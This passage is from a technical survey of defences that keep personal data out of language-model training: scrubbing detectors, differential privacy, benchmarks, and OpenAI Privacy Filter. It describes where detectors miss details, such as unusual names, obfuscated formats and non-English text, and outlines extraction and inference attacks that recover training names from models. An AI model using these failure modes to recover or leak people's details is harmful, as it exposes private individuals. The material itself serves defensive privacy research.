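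At the extreme, a detector might miss 3% of names every time and find all the others every time. Its recall would still be 97%, with a very different result:

| | Independent misses | Same names missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions left in the text | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| People still named | about 26,000 | 3,000 |
| Mentions left for each of them | about 1.1 | 10 |

Actual detectors fall between the two columns. Independent misses affect more people but are easier to repair, because the shop can search the whole collection for every name the detector found anywhere. If misses were independent, the detector would have a 0.03¹⁰ chance of missing all ten mentions of a person, which is less than one in a quadrillion, so the search would catch nearly everybody whose name is always spelled the same way. The search doesn't help Adomite, because the detector never found that name.

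Human checkers can miss the same identifiers as automated detectors. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), both the annotators of hospital notes and the standard detector had missed local terms such as operating-room codes and "TCH", a hospital's abbreviation. After experts relabelled the ten notes with the largest discrepancies, the detector's measured recall on them fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. When misses are correlated, a recall figure is also less certain than it would be with the same number of independent spans. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a scrubber for clinical notes, therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole notes instead of single spans.

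### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy needs no detector. It limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, whatever the record contains. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Let D be the shop's emails and D′ the same emails without Marta's. Let S be the set of models that answer a certain prompt with her phone number. Training on D′ might produce such a model by luck, say with probability one in a million. If ε is 2, training on D can raise that probability to at most e² ≈ 7.4 in a million, plus a tiny extra allowance, δ. If ε and δ were both 0, the model could learn nothing from Marta's email.

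The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training computes a change to the weights for each example in a batch. DP-SGD shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size C:

clip(v, C) = v × min(1, C/‖v‖)

where v is the proposed change and ‖v‖ its length. It then adds random noise, scaled to C, to the batch's total before updating the weights. No single email can push the weights far, and the noise hides most of what its push reveals.

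The guarantee weakens quickly when several records contain the same secret, because ε becomes kε for k records. If Marta's number is in ten emails and ε is 2, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The bound on that one-in-a-million chance is then far above 1, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit, though actual leakage may be much lower.

The shop could treat everything one customer writes as a single record. That covers details Marta repeats herself, but not those in an email from her sister or a note by a shop assistant. Brown and colleagues, for example, found an Enron employee who had sent his wife's social security number to a coworker. Lukas and colleagues point out that differential privacy hides who contributed a text without considering whom the text is about.

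VaultGemma is a small language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens, with repeated sequences counted as separate records. The team prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. Training this way lowered the model's quality to roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

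Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated text directly in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training set. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model trained without differential privacy. Google hasn't released VaultGemma's training data, so the number of times each passage appears in it is unknown. Still, the result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which doesn't cover text that recurs across many sequences.

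The two defences therefore fail in different places. For Marta's phone number, with each email as one record:

| Where the number stands | Scrubbing | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email, detected | Removed | Firm limit | Removed |
| One email, missed | No protection | Firm limit | Firm limit |
| Ten emails, all detected | Removed | Very weak limit | Removed |
| Ten emails, all missed | No protection | Very weak limit | Very weak limit |

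The last row would matter little if misses were independent, because a detector with 97% recall would almost never miss all ten. But it can easily miss all ten with names like Adomite.

### Adding noise only where it is needed

DP-SGD protects every word of every email, including "Hello" and "thank you", which makes the model's predictions less accurate. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) restricts the protection to sensitive tokens. A policy function F, which this report calls a detector, marks each token as sensitive or not. The inequality stays the same, but it only has to hold for datasets that differ in one record's sensitive content. It must therefore be hard to tell from the model whether a record contained "My ID is 123" or "My ID is 456", but it can be easy to tell whether it contained "Hello there" or "Hi there".

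Their training method uses ordinary updates for harmless tokens and noisy ones for sensitive tokens. It also adds noise to the network's running summary of the text so far, which would otherwise carry sensitive information into the next ordinary update. On Wikipedia articles, with every digit treated as sensitive, perplexity was 160, compared with 306 under full DP-SGD at about the same ε and 61 without any protection.

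The guarantee covers only what F marks. Shi and colleagues tested this by inserting "My ID is 341752" into the training text ten times and making the detector miss the number. They compared their selective method with plain masking. As the models got better at predicting text, those trained with either method came to rank the secret high among all possible numbers. At intermediate stages the selective method leaked less, perhaps because the noise added for detected digits also slowed the learning of the missed number.

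Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) conclude in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* that if the detector is perfect, masking alone completely protects the marked text (ε = 0), and if it isn't, selective differential privacy gives no finite ε for the secrets it misses. Selective differential privacy is still useful because a model can learn from noisy updates what a phone number looks like, whereas masking teaches it nothing about the digits.

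### Confidentially redacted training

Zhao and colleagues designed their method for imperfect detectors. They call a secret (ε, δ)-confidential if training on the real text and training on the same text with that secret masked, as if the scrubber had caught it, satisfy the differential privacy inequality. Because the masked text still includes the rest of Marta's email, the definition allows the email's existence to become known as long as the number stays hidden.

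The method, confidentially redacted training, has four steps:

1. Replace every repeated sentence after its first occurrence with a mask.
2. Run a main detector and mask the spans that it finds.
3. Run a second, much more cautious detector. Put every sentence that it flags, and every sentence that contains a mask, in a private set. The rest form a public set.
4. Alternate between ordinary training on the public set and DP-SGD on the private set.

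Masked sentences get noisy training even though their secrets have been removed. If they got ordinary training, a secret that the main detector missed would cause noisy training in the real world but ordinary training in the comparison world, and that difference could itself reveal something.

The theorem assumes that the DP-SGD step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy and that the cautious detector flags every secret that the main detector misses. Then every secret x is (ε(x), δ)-confidential, where

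ε(x) = 0 if the main detector finds x, and ε(x) = ε if it misses x

A second version drops the assumption that the two detectors together catch everything. It takes a secret drawn at random from some distribution, and lets the main detector miss a share γ of such secrets and the cautious detector a share δ₂. The guarantee then has

ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = γδ + δ₂

With ε = 1 and a main detector that misses one secret in ten, ε′ is about 0.16, so even a mediocre scrubber strengthens the guarantee considerably. The weak point is δ₂, which carries over into the result in full. A secret that the cautious detector also misses goes into ordinary training with no protection.

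It is doubtful that real detectors are good enough. Zhao and colleagues built both their main detector and their cautious one from the same NER model. The cautious detector flags everything the model tags, plus any untagged text with a confidence score below 0.9. On 200 hand-labelled examples, it caught every secret but raised many false alarms, while the main detector caught 90% of the secrets. A clean sample gives limited assurance, as it does when someone checks scrubbed emails by hand. The experiments set δ at 0.00008. To keep δ₂ that low, the cautious detector could miss only 8 secrets in 100,000, and 200 examples are too few to establish that.

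The cautious detector has an easier task than a normal scrubber, since it only has to flag something in the right sentence. Names and numbers will usually trigger it, but "I have Crohn's disease" might not, because a model with no label for illnesses could classify every word as ordinary with high confidence. So the secrets that Brown and colleagues worry about are the most likely to end up in the public set. The shop can guarantee that the assumption holds by flagging every sentence, but then it is running DP-SGD on all its text and takes the full loss in quality.

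Repetition remains a problem too. The first step removes identical sentences, but it leaves Marta's number in place if the number appears in ten differently worded emails. For a group of distinct secrets, the theorem gives a combined ε proportional to the number of secrets that the main detector misses. (The published statement has "detects", but the proof requires "misses".) Ten undetected copies in different sentences again mean a limit of 10ε. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the method prevented the memorisation of inserted numbers even when the main detector missed half the secrets, so protection can be better in practice than the bound guarantees.

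Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, address repetition directly. They consider a company that trains a model on its own code and wants to keep trade secrets from some of its employees. Under their definition, if nobody could guess a secret beforehand with probability above p, nobody with the model may recover it with probability above r. The company chooses r for each secret, and an algorithm selects training examples so that no secret appears too often for its chosen level of protection. In their experiments, this selection allowed about eight times less noise.

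To apply Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues' definition, the company has to list its secrets and say which examples contain each one. They describe this as perhaps the hardest part, and leave the design of good detection methods as an open problem.

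## How well detectors perform when tested

Apart from ordinary differential privacy, every defence described so far depends on how much sensitive text a detector finds. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are collections of text in which people or software have marked the sensitive spans. They run a detector on the text with the marks removed and compare the spans it finds with the marked ones. Scores for the same detector vary widely between benchmarks, partly because the texts and scoring methods differ.

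### Building and scoring a benchmark

Benchmarks give annotators different rules for what to mark. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of a card number with only its last four digits showing, which could reasonably count as sensitive or not. Business phone numbers cause the same disagreement. SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, marks only details about the person asking. If Marta's message were in that set and also named her doctor, a detector that removed both names would be scored right for hers and wrong for the doctor's.

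The next choice is what counts as a match. Suppose a detector marks "Marta" but not "Lindqvist":

| Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact span | One miss and one false alarm |
| Partial span | One hit |
| By token | One token found, one missed |

Partial matching gives full credit to a detector that marks only "Marta" in "Marta Lindqvist", even though the surname stays in the text. Exact matching can be too harsh, because a detector that marks "Marta Lindqvist in" removes the whole name but gets no credit.

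A detector's score also depends on whether researchers count spans, documents or people. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a test on 100 documents containing 900 personal details, 100 of each of nine kinds. One design used only patterns and a rule for the name of the person each document was about. It found 800 of the details, a recall of 88.9%. The 100 it missed were all names of referees, such as "Greta Fontaine", which weren't supplied to the software in advance and which no pattern could describe. If each document had one referee, as seems likely from the counts, every document still contained a name, and the share of documents fully scrubbed would be zero.

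Scoring by person is less common. The Text Anonymization Benchmark's rule for repeated names is a step towards it. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) goes further by measuring what a reader could still infer about each person in 15 categories, such as age and occupation.

### Patterns and models on web-scale text

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of detectors on the web text used to train language models. They sorted personal information by type and risk, drawing on definitions from several countries. They then used regular expressions and automatic detection tools to search two public training sets, C4 and the Pile, for high-risk details such as email addresses and card numbers. They found shortcomings in the existing approaches and argued for definitions that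 better account for differences between countries.

A follow-up, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, reports that model-based tools such as Presidio are slightly more accurate than patterns, but far too slow to run on a training set. In *Redacting Personal Data*, patterns took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per document and Presidio took 37.6. At those speeds, one processor would get through a billion documents in about two days with patterns and 435 days with Presidio. A large company could finish sooner by paying for more processors.

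The follow-up therefore improved the patterns instead. Annotators checked 1,750 detections by hand, and the new patterns did better than an existing set in 17 of 20 comparisons. The existing patterns couldn't handle American phone numbers that began with +1. Checking detections takes much less work than labelling whole documents, but it measures only precision, because the annotators never see what the detector missed.

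### The main test sets

Clinical notes have long been used to test detectors, and the i2b2/UTHealth corpus is a classic set. Published recall on clinical text reaches 99.6%, but *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* treats about 95% as the practical benchmark for direct identifiers in such notes. Under one set of assumptions, it calculated that the search queries it examined required 97.6% recall. It had no recall figure for the tool that had processed those queries.

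The Text Anonymization Benchmark consists of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. *Privasis* (Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has about 1,200 documents averaging 843 words. Annotators marked eight categories of detail, including people, places, dates and case numbers, and labelled each span as a direct or indirect identifier. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) counts 127 cases in the test portion, while *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) counts 555 documents. The second count is probably higher because several annotators marked the same cases.

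Those 555 documents contain 1,612 direct identifiers and 19,197 indirect ones, so a detector could miss every direct identifier and still have an overall recall of 92%. Yet *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* reports that masking the direct identifiers lowered a model's average rating of the documents' sensitivity by 0.34, while masking the indirect ones lowered it by 0.23.

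Current tools are much worse at indirect identifiers. *RAT-Bench* (2026) measures how often scrubbing stops an attacker from identifying a personal attribute that the original text revealed. For dates of birth, most tools succeeded more than 30–40% of the time. Some also did reasonably well on race and state of residence in easy texts. For other attributes, success rarely exceeded 20%, and it mostly fell below 10% when the text only implied the attribute. This measure is stricter than span recall because one remaining clue can reveal the attribute even if the detector has removed several others.

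Synthetic benchmarks don't publish real people's details, so they can be much larger. PII-Masking-300k, from the group AI4Privacy, has 47,728 test examples in six languages. OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has an F1 score of 96% on this benchmark, and claims state-of-the-art performance on a corrected version of it.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter is a detector that OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI (2026) describes the detector in a model card, a document on a model's design, test results and limits. The company first trained a small language model to predict the next token. It then replaced the output layer with one that labels tokens, and trained the model on labelled examples. Unlike an ordinary next-token predictor, the resulting model can use the words after a token as well as those before it.

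It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. The shop could scrub Marta's email without sending it to another company. It detects eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `private_person` | Names, usernames and handles of private people |
| `private_address` | Addresses and specific locations linked to a private person |
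| `private_email` | Personal email addresses |
| `private_phone` | Phone numbers of private people |
| `private_url` | Web and IP addresses that identify a private person or are meant for a private audience |
| `private_date` | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
| `account_number` | Card, bank and other account numbers |
| `secret` | Passwords, API keys and other credentials |

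The labels extend the B, I and O scheme with E for the end of a span and S for a span of one token. That gives four labels for each of the eight categories and one for ordinary text, or 33 in all. The Viterbi algorithm then chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels instead of choosing each label separately.

Suppose the model gives "Marta" a probability of 0.6 for B, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for O, and gives "Lindqvist" 0.4 for E and 0.6 for O. Choosing the best label for each token would give B and then O, a name that begins and never ends. Leaving aside the algorithm's adjustable settings, the valid sequences score as follows:

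```
B then E   (mark "Marta Lindqvist")   0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
S then O   (mark "Marta" only)        0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
O then O   (mark nothing)             0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
```

The algorithm marks the whole name, even though the model assigned the surname a higher probability of being ordinary text. Users can change the settings to favour longer spans and higher recall, or the reverse.

Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, so most documents don't need splitting. But each of its eight layers uses only the 128 tokens on either side of a given token, so information can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens through all the layers. OpenAI tested messages in which the writer announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the announcement and the number grew. OpenAI suggests that the training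 data contained too few examples of this kind, but the limited window is another possible cause.

These are the main scores in the model card:

| Test set | Precision (tokens) | Recall (tokens) | F1 (tokens) | F1 (spans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.6% |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected | 96.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| CredData (credentials in code) | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% | 61.7% |
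| SPY (medical and legal questions) | 41.4% | 79.5% | 54.5% | not given |

The correction dealt with spans that Privacy Filter had marked and the dataset had not. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, classified about 10,000 of them as real personal details that the dataset had failed to label. People checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI also tried to review spans that the dataset had labeled and Privacy Filter had not marked, but GPT-5.4's decisions matched people's only 85% of the time, so the company left those labels unchanged. The correction was reasonable, but it could only raise Privacy Filter's score.

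The gap between the token and span scores on CredData comes partly from passwords and keys that Privacy Filter found but marked with the wrong boundaries. If it misses the last few characters of a key, most of the key's tokens still count as correct, but the missed characters stay in the text and may make the key easier for an attacker to guess.

OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool or a substitute for policy review. It can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and new kinds of credential. It can also remove ordinary nouns and the names of public figures. OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive text, including medical, legal and financial text, and advises users to test the detector on their own documents first.

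The categories are fixed unless a user trains the model further. None of them covers illnesses, so the model would leave "Crohn's disease" in Marta's email even if it made no mistakes. The boundaries of the categories are also less clear in practice than in their definitions. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, the model masks a product launch date as a private date and a project file number as an account number.

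### Why synthetic sets flatter detectors

Invented personal details are often easier to recognise than real ones. *RedactionBench* (2026) lists typical toy values, including digit runs such as 123456, phone numbers with the fictional 555 exchange, and strings like "abc123". A detector can learn these patterns, but they won't help it recognise a real customer's details.

Synthetic sentences also tend to announce what is coming, as in "my phone number is". OpenAI measured how much Privacy Filter depends on such clues by testing it on simple English examples with the clue before the detail, after it, or missing:

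| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |

People who sign off with only a name and a number give no clue that it is a phone number. The phone numbers that Privacy Filter misses are therefore a problem for the shop, although a regular expression could catch many of them.

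A third advantage comes from training on one part of a dataset and testing on another, because the two parts share sentence patterns and labeling rules. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's F1 on SPY from 54.5% to 96.2% by training it on a tenth of SPY's training examples. The model may have become better at finding personal details in general, but such a large gain from so few examples suggests that it mostly learned SPY's conventions.

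Some of those conventions are doubtful. Hsu and Berlin relabelled an AI4Privacy dataset using a language model and written definitions. In five categories of number, including passports and bank cards, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the dataset labels as containing a passport number. A detector trained on such examples may learn to mark any string of the right shape, including order codes in emails. The new labels are also open to dispute. Two other language models judged a sample of the removed labels and agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases.

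The choice of labels also affects which detector performs best. Hsu and Berlin trained a small detector on 1.12 million examples that they had relabelled in the same way. They compared it with Privacy Filter and two other detectors, after setting each detector's threshold to produce few false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels, but 9 of 14 under the original labels.

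### The same detectors on other text

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the detector on 32 benchmarks without further training. F1 was 85.5% on AI4Privacy data, but only 46.4% on SPY's medical questions and 45.3% on its legal ones. (Presidio scored lower still on both.) These figures look alarming, but most of the fall is in precision:

| Privacy Filter on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
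|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 86.2% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| SPY, medical | 32.4% | 81.8% | 46.4% |
| SPY, legal | 31.4% | 81.4% | 45.3% |
| Financial documents in English | 63.8% | 49.0% | 55.4% |

Recall on the medical questions was only three points lower than on AI4Privacy. Some of the lost precision also comes from SPY's rule that only the questioner's details count. The financial documents are more worrying for privacy, because Privacy Filter missed half the marked spans in them. Uppala attributes this to details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, which have no fixed format.

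GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, had a recall of 94.9% on the medical questions with only a written instruction. A much smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored higher than Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on about 500 labelled examples. That comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted partial matches from it but required exact ones from Privacy Filter. Still, training a detector on a few hundred of its own labelled emails might help the shop more than choosing one that scores better on other people's data.

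Real writing is harder again. Ji and colleagues tested several detectors on 13,613 pieces of student writing from an online course, which contained 2,893 names, email addresses, phone numbers and personal web addresses:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio with its standard language model | 71.0% | 15.1% |
| Presidio with a transformer model | 83.7% | 20.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 92.1% | 24.6% |
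| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 77.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 95.9% | 60.4% |
| The same, with a verifier | 80.2% | 88.9% |

Presidio found all 900 details in the test in *Redacting Personal Data*, but with its standard language model it missed 29% of those in the student writing. That benchmark counted only students' own details as sensitive, so Azure's marking of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates counted as false alarms, although a shop might not mind losing those names. The verifier's second check removed most of the false alarms but also discarded 453 real details that the fine-tuned model had found.

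A detector that does well on one kind of text may not do well on another. Ji and colleagues also tested the detectors on conversations between teachers and students, with invented names in place of the originals. Presidio's recall with the transformer model rose to 93.7%, while Azure's fell to 81.7%. The version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the student writing found only 78.8% of the names in the conversations. After further training on ten of the conversations, it found 98.9% of the names in the rest.

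### Four scrubbers and one famous name

In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) ran Privacy Filter, Presidio, Amazon Comprehend and Google Cloud DLP on 1,841 Enron emails of at most 500 words, each of which mentioned Ken Lay, the company's chairman. They used each tool without further training and set it to accept every candidate it found. They then searched the results for the exact name, ignoring capitalization.

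| Tool | Emails still containing "Ken Lay" | Share | Strongest remaining link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 225 | 12.2% | 0.305 |
| Presidio | 17 | 0.9% | 0.191 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 9 | 0.5% | 0.195 |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0 | 0% | 0.143 |

Privacy Filter's poor result may partly reflect its purpose, because OpenAI designed it to distinguish private people from public information, and Lay was a well-known executive. But it removed his name from nearly 88% of the emails, so it wasn't consistently treating him as a public figure.

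The ranking may not hold for other people's names. Presidio removed the short English name "Ken Lay" from 99% of the emails, but it missed 17% to 31% of the student names in the tests by Ji and colleagues. The search ignored forms such as "Kenneth Lay" and "Mr. Lay", so the emails could still name him even where the count is zero. The table also doesn't show how much harmless text each tool removed. Cloud DLP accepted even findings that it rated very unlikely, which probably caused many false alarms.

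The last column comes from a test that looks for clues besides the name. It takes two emails, x and y, and their scrubbed versions, x′ and y′. An embedding model measures the distance in meaning, D, between two texts. If x′ is closer to the original y than to y′, then x′ probably still contains something related to what the scrubber removed from y. The size of this violation is

v(x, y) = max(0, D(x′, y′) − D(x′, y))

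and a tool's score is the largest violation over all pairs. For scale, Bissias and colleagues measured the links between sentences about oranges and sentences about lemons in a similar way, and 99% of them were weaker than 0.085.

With Cloud DLP, the pair with the largest violation included an email whose writer told the recipient that he had sold "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy it. Anyone who followed the Enron case could guess who the recipient was, but a search for his name would not have found this clue. The score depends on a single worst pair, so it doesn't show how common such clues are, and using a different embedding model might reveal different ones.

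### Whole records and frontier models

Large language models can follow much more flexible instructions than a detector with fixed categories. Kim and colleagues tested how reliably they do so on invented medical, legal, financial and personal records of about 600 words. The instructions could call for removing any kind of detail. For example, one might ask the model to delete a patient's name, change "March 3rd" to "early March" and keep the name of the clinic.

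A removal counted as a failure if the detail was still there word for word, or if another model could guess it from the scrubbed text. It also failed if that model's guess came as close to the truth as its guess from the original record. There were two test sets. The standard one contained records that the researchers' own multi-step method had scrubbed perfectly, and the hard one contained records on which it had failed. GPT-5 got these results:

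| GPT-5 | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Details successfully removed | 90.2% | 78.8% |
| Records with every requested detail removed | 73.9% | 16.3% |
| Records that also kept everything they should | 70.1% | 13.1% |

If a model handles each detail correctly with probability 0.9, it gets all three details in a record right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. That is very close to the standard result, and the instructions named about three targets on average. However, a target could be a whole group covering several details, such as "all information related to locations". Groups made up 60% of targets in the standard set and 87% in the hard set. This difference probably explains more of the sharp drop on the hard set than length does, since the hard records were only about 50 words longer.

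In 67% of GPT-5's failures, the detail was still in the text word for word. The models tested had the most trouble with names and dates. After training on this kind of task, a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, did slightly better than GPT-5 on the standard set (72.5%) and slightly worse on the hard set (12.4%). OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well do better, but even at a low error rate, the chance of missing something grows with the number of details in a record.

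### Whose names detectors miss

Ji and colleagues grouped the names in the student writing by the region where each surname is most common, and compared recall:

| Region | Names | Presidio | Azure | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 858 | 90.9% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Europe | 410 | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| Asia | 500 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| Africa | 238 | 76.5% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

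Presidio missed 23.5% of the African names and 9.1% of those from the Americas, so it was about two and a half times as likely to leave a student's name in the text if the name was African. Azure's gap was smaller in percentage points, but its miss rate for African names was about three times as high as for names from the Americas. Both differences were statistically significant. The fine-tuned model showed no significant gap between regions, which suggests that the problem comes from the training data rather than the names themselves. Surnames are only a rough guide to origin, but grouping errors would normally make a real gap look smaller.

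Recall for men's and women's names differed by less than one percentage point in all three detectors, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers inferred gender from first names and considered only two groups.

### Other languages

The measured gaps between major European languages are small. On the PII-Masking-300k examples, Privacy Filter's recall was 93.7% in Dutch and between 95.9% and 96.9% in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Uppala found that Privacy Filter scored slightly better on customer-support messages in French, German and Spanish than on those in English. Presidio did worse in all three languages than in English.

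Recall is lower in languages other than English. In a test where a clue came just before the sensitive detail, OpenAI reported recall of 95.6% in English and between 71.5% (Turkish) and 82.1% (Korean) in eleven other languages. The true gap may be smaller, because OpenAI's model card elsewhere gives an English recall of 86.3% for what appear to be the same 1,181 examples.

Uppala reports much worse results on a benchmark of names in encyclopaedic text, where Privacy Filter's F1 was 27% in Hindi, 4% in Farsi and 3% in Ukrainian. Such text is largely about public figures, whose names Privacy Filter is supposed to leave alone. Its F1 was also low in English (40%) and in Italian (5%), a language it handled well on PII-Masking-300k. On OpenAI's synthetic examples, recall was 89.0% in Russian and 85.6% in Arabic, whose scripts are close to those of Ukrainian and Farsi. Performance on private Ukrainian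 emails is probably somewhere between these results, and the shop would have to label some emails to measure it.

The low scores are more likely due to a lack of training text in some languages than to the software splitting words in some scripts into many small pieces. Uppala tested the second explanation and found that it doesn't fit, because Privacy Filter did far better in Hindi than in Farsi even though Hindi words break into more pieces.

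### Typing errors, odd formats and stray numbers

People write phone numbers in words, break up email addresses to avoid spam, and paste text with strange line breaks. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on invented examples of each:

| Format | Examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or unusual spaces | 270 | 63.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 67.4% | 71.5% |
| Letters spelled out ("charlie oscar") | 115 | 69.4% | 27.3% |
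| Line breaks inside a detail | 219 | 81.2% | 45.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 247 | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| "At" and "dot" in addresses | 85 | 97.6% | 56.1% |

The last row shows progress on a weakness that Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2022, but Privacy Filter still misses about a third of the details whose digits are written as words. Precision is low for spelled-out letters because "Charlie" and "Oscar", which stand for C and O, are also names.

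Typing errors cause false alarms too. In the student writing, both Presidio and Azure could mistake text with a missing space after a full stop, such as "menu.Keep", for a web address. Partly for this reason, Presidio marked more than 2,200 pieces of ordinary text as web addresses, compared with about 180 real ones.

Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, tested a wider range of formats. They had a language model write about 17,000 passages around 16 kinds of personal detail from India, Britain, the United States and elsewhere, and ran three free detectors on them: Presidio, Piiranha and StarPII. People had downloaded Piiranha about 300,000 times and StarPII about 580,000 times. This table gives the share of passages in which each detector found nothing at all:

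| Type of passage | Piiranha | Presidio | StarPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, names the kind of detail | 22% | 3% | 54% |
| Plain, doesn't name it | 39% | 12% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, doesn't name it | 56% | 21% | 98% |
| Noisy, names the kind of detail | 7% | 1% | 26% |

StarPII's developers trained it to find personal details in program code, so its failure on ordinary prose is unsurprising, but that failure shows the risk of choosing a detector by its popularity. Piiranha was meant for ordinary text, but it found nothing in 61% of the passages built around vehicle registrations and 47% of those built around passport numbers.

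The detectors were less likely to find nothing at all in the noisy passages, which contained typing errors and informal spellings, than in the plain ones. This doesn't show that typing errors are harmless, because the passages often contained other personal details besides the one under test, and finding any of them was enough to avoid a blank result. A fair test would compare the same sentences with and without the errors.

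When the three detectors found the intended detail, they gave it the wrong type 67% of the time. They labeled bank account and card numbers as dates, among other types. This does no harm if the scrubber replaces everything detected with [MASK]. But a scrubber that inserts surrogates could replace a card number with a date, and one that ignores dates, as Equalify's does, would leave an account number mislabeled as a date in the text.

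Detectors can also mistake ordinary numbers for phone numbers. The student writing that Ji and colleagues used for testing contained only nine real phone numbers. Azure found eight of them but wrongly marked another 161 pieces of text as phone numbers, while Presidio found eight and made 37 such mistakes. With so few real numbers, each tool's recall of 89% is very uncertain, since one more miss would have lowered it to 78%.

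## Experiments on models trained on scrubbed text

A detector's recall shows how many sensitive spans stay in the text, but not how many a model will later reveal. To measure that, researchers train one model on the original text and another on the scrubbed text, then attack both. Lukas and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023. Scrubbing cut the extraction of names to zero in their tests, but this result is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

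### Court cases, emails and clinic reviews

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on three sets of text: about 118,000 short passages from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, a sample of the Enron emails, and Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health services. They compared ordinary training with scrubbing, differential privacy (ε = 8), and both together. Their heavy scrubber combined Presidio with Flair, an NER tool, and masked 21 kinds of detail, including percentages, nationalities and titles of works of art as well as names and phone numbers.

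For the extraction attack, they had each model write 256 tokens from an empty prompt, 15,000 times over, and collected the names that GPT-2 didn't already produce before fine-tuning. These are the results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on the court cases:

| | Undefended | Differential privacy | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of the training names recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
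| Extraction: share of the collected names that were real | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction of a masked name | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 or 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

On the scrubbed model, the inference attack did no better than random guessing, which picks the right one of 100 candidates 1% of the time. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random training sentence higher than a random sentence from outside the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

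Lukas and colleagues measured the undefended model's perplexity both with and without masking the personal details in its output. It was 9 without masking and 14 with it. The scrubbed model's perplexity was 16, and comparing this with 14 is fairer because users get masks instead of names in both cases.

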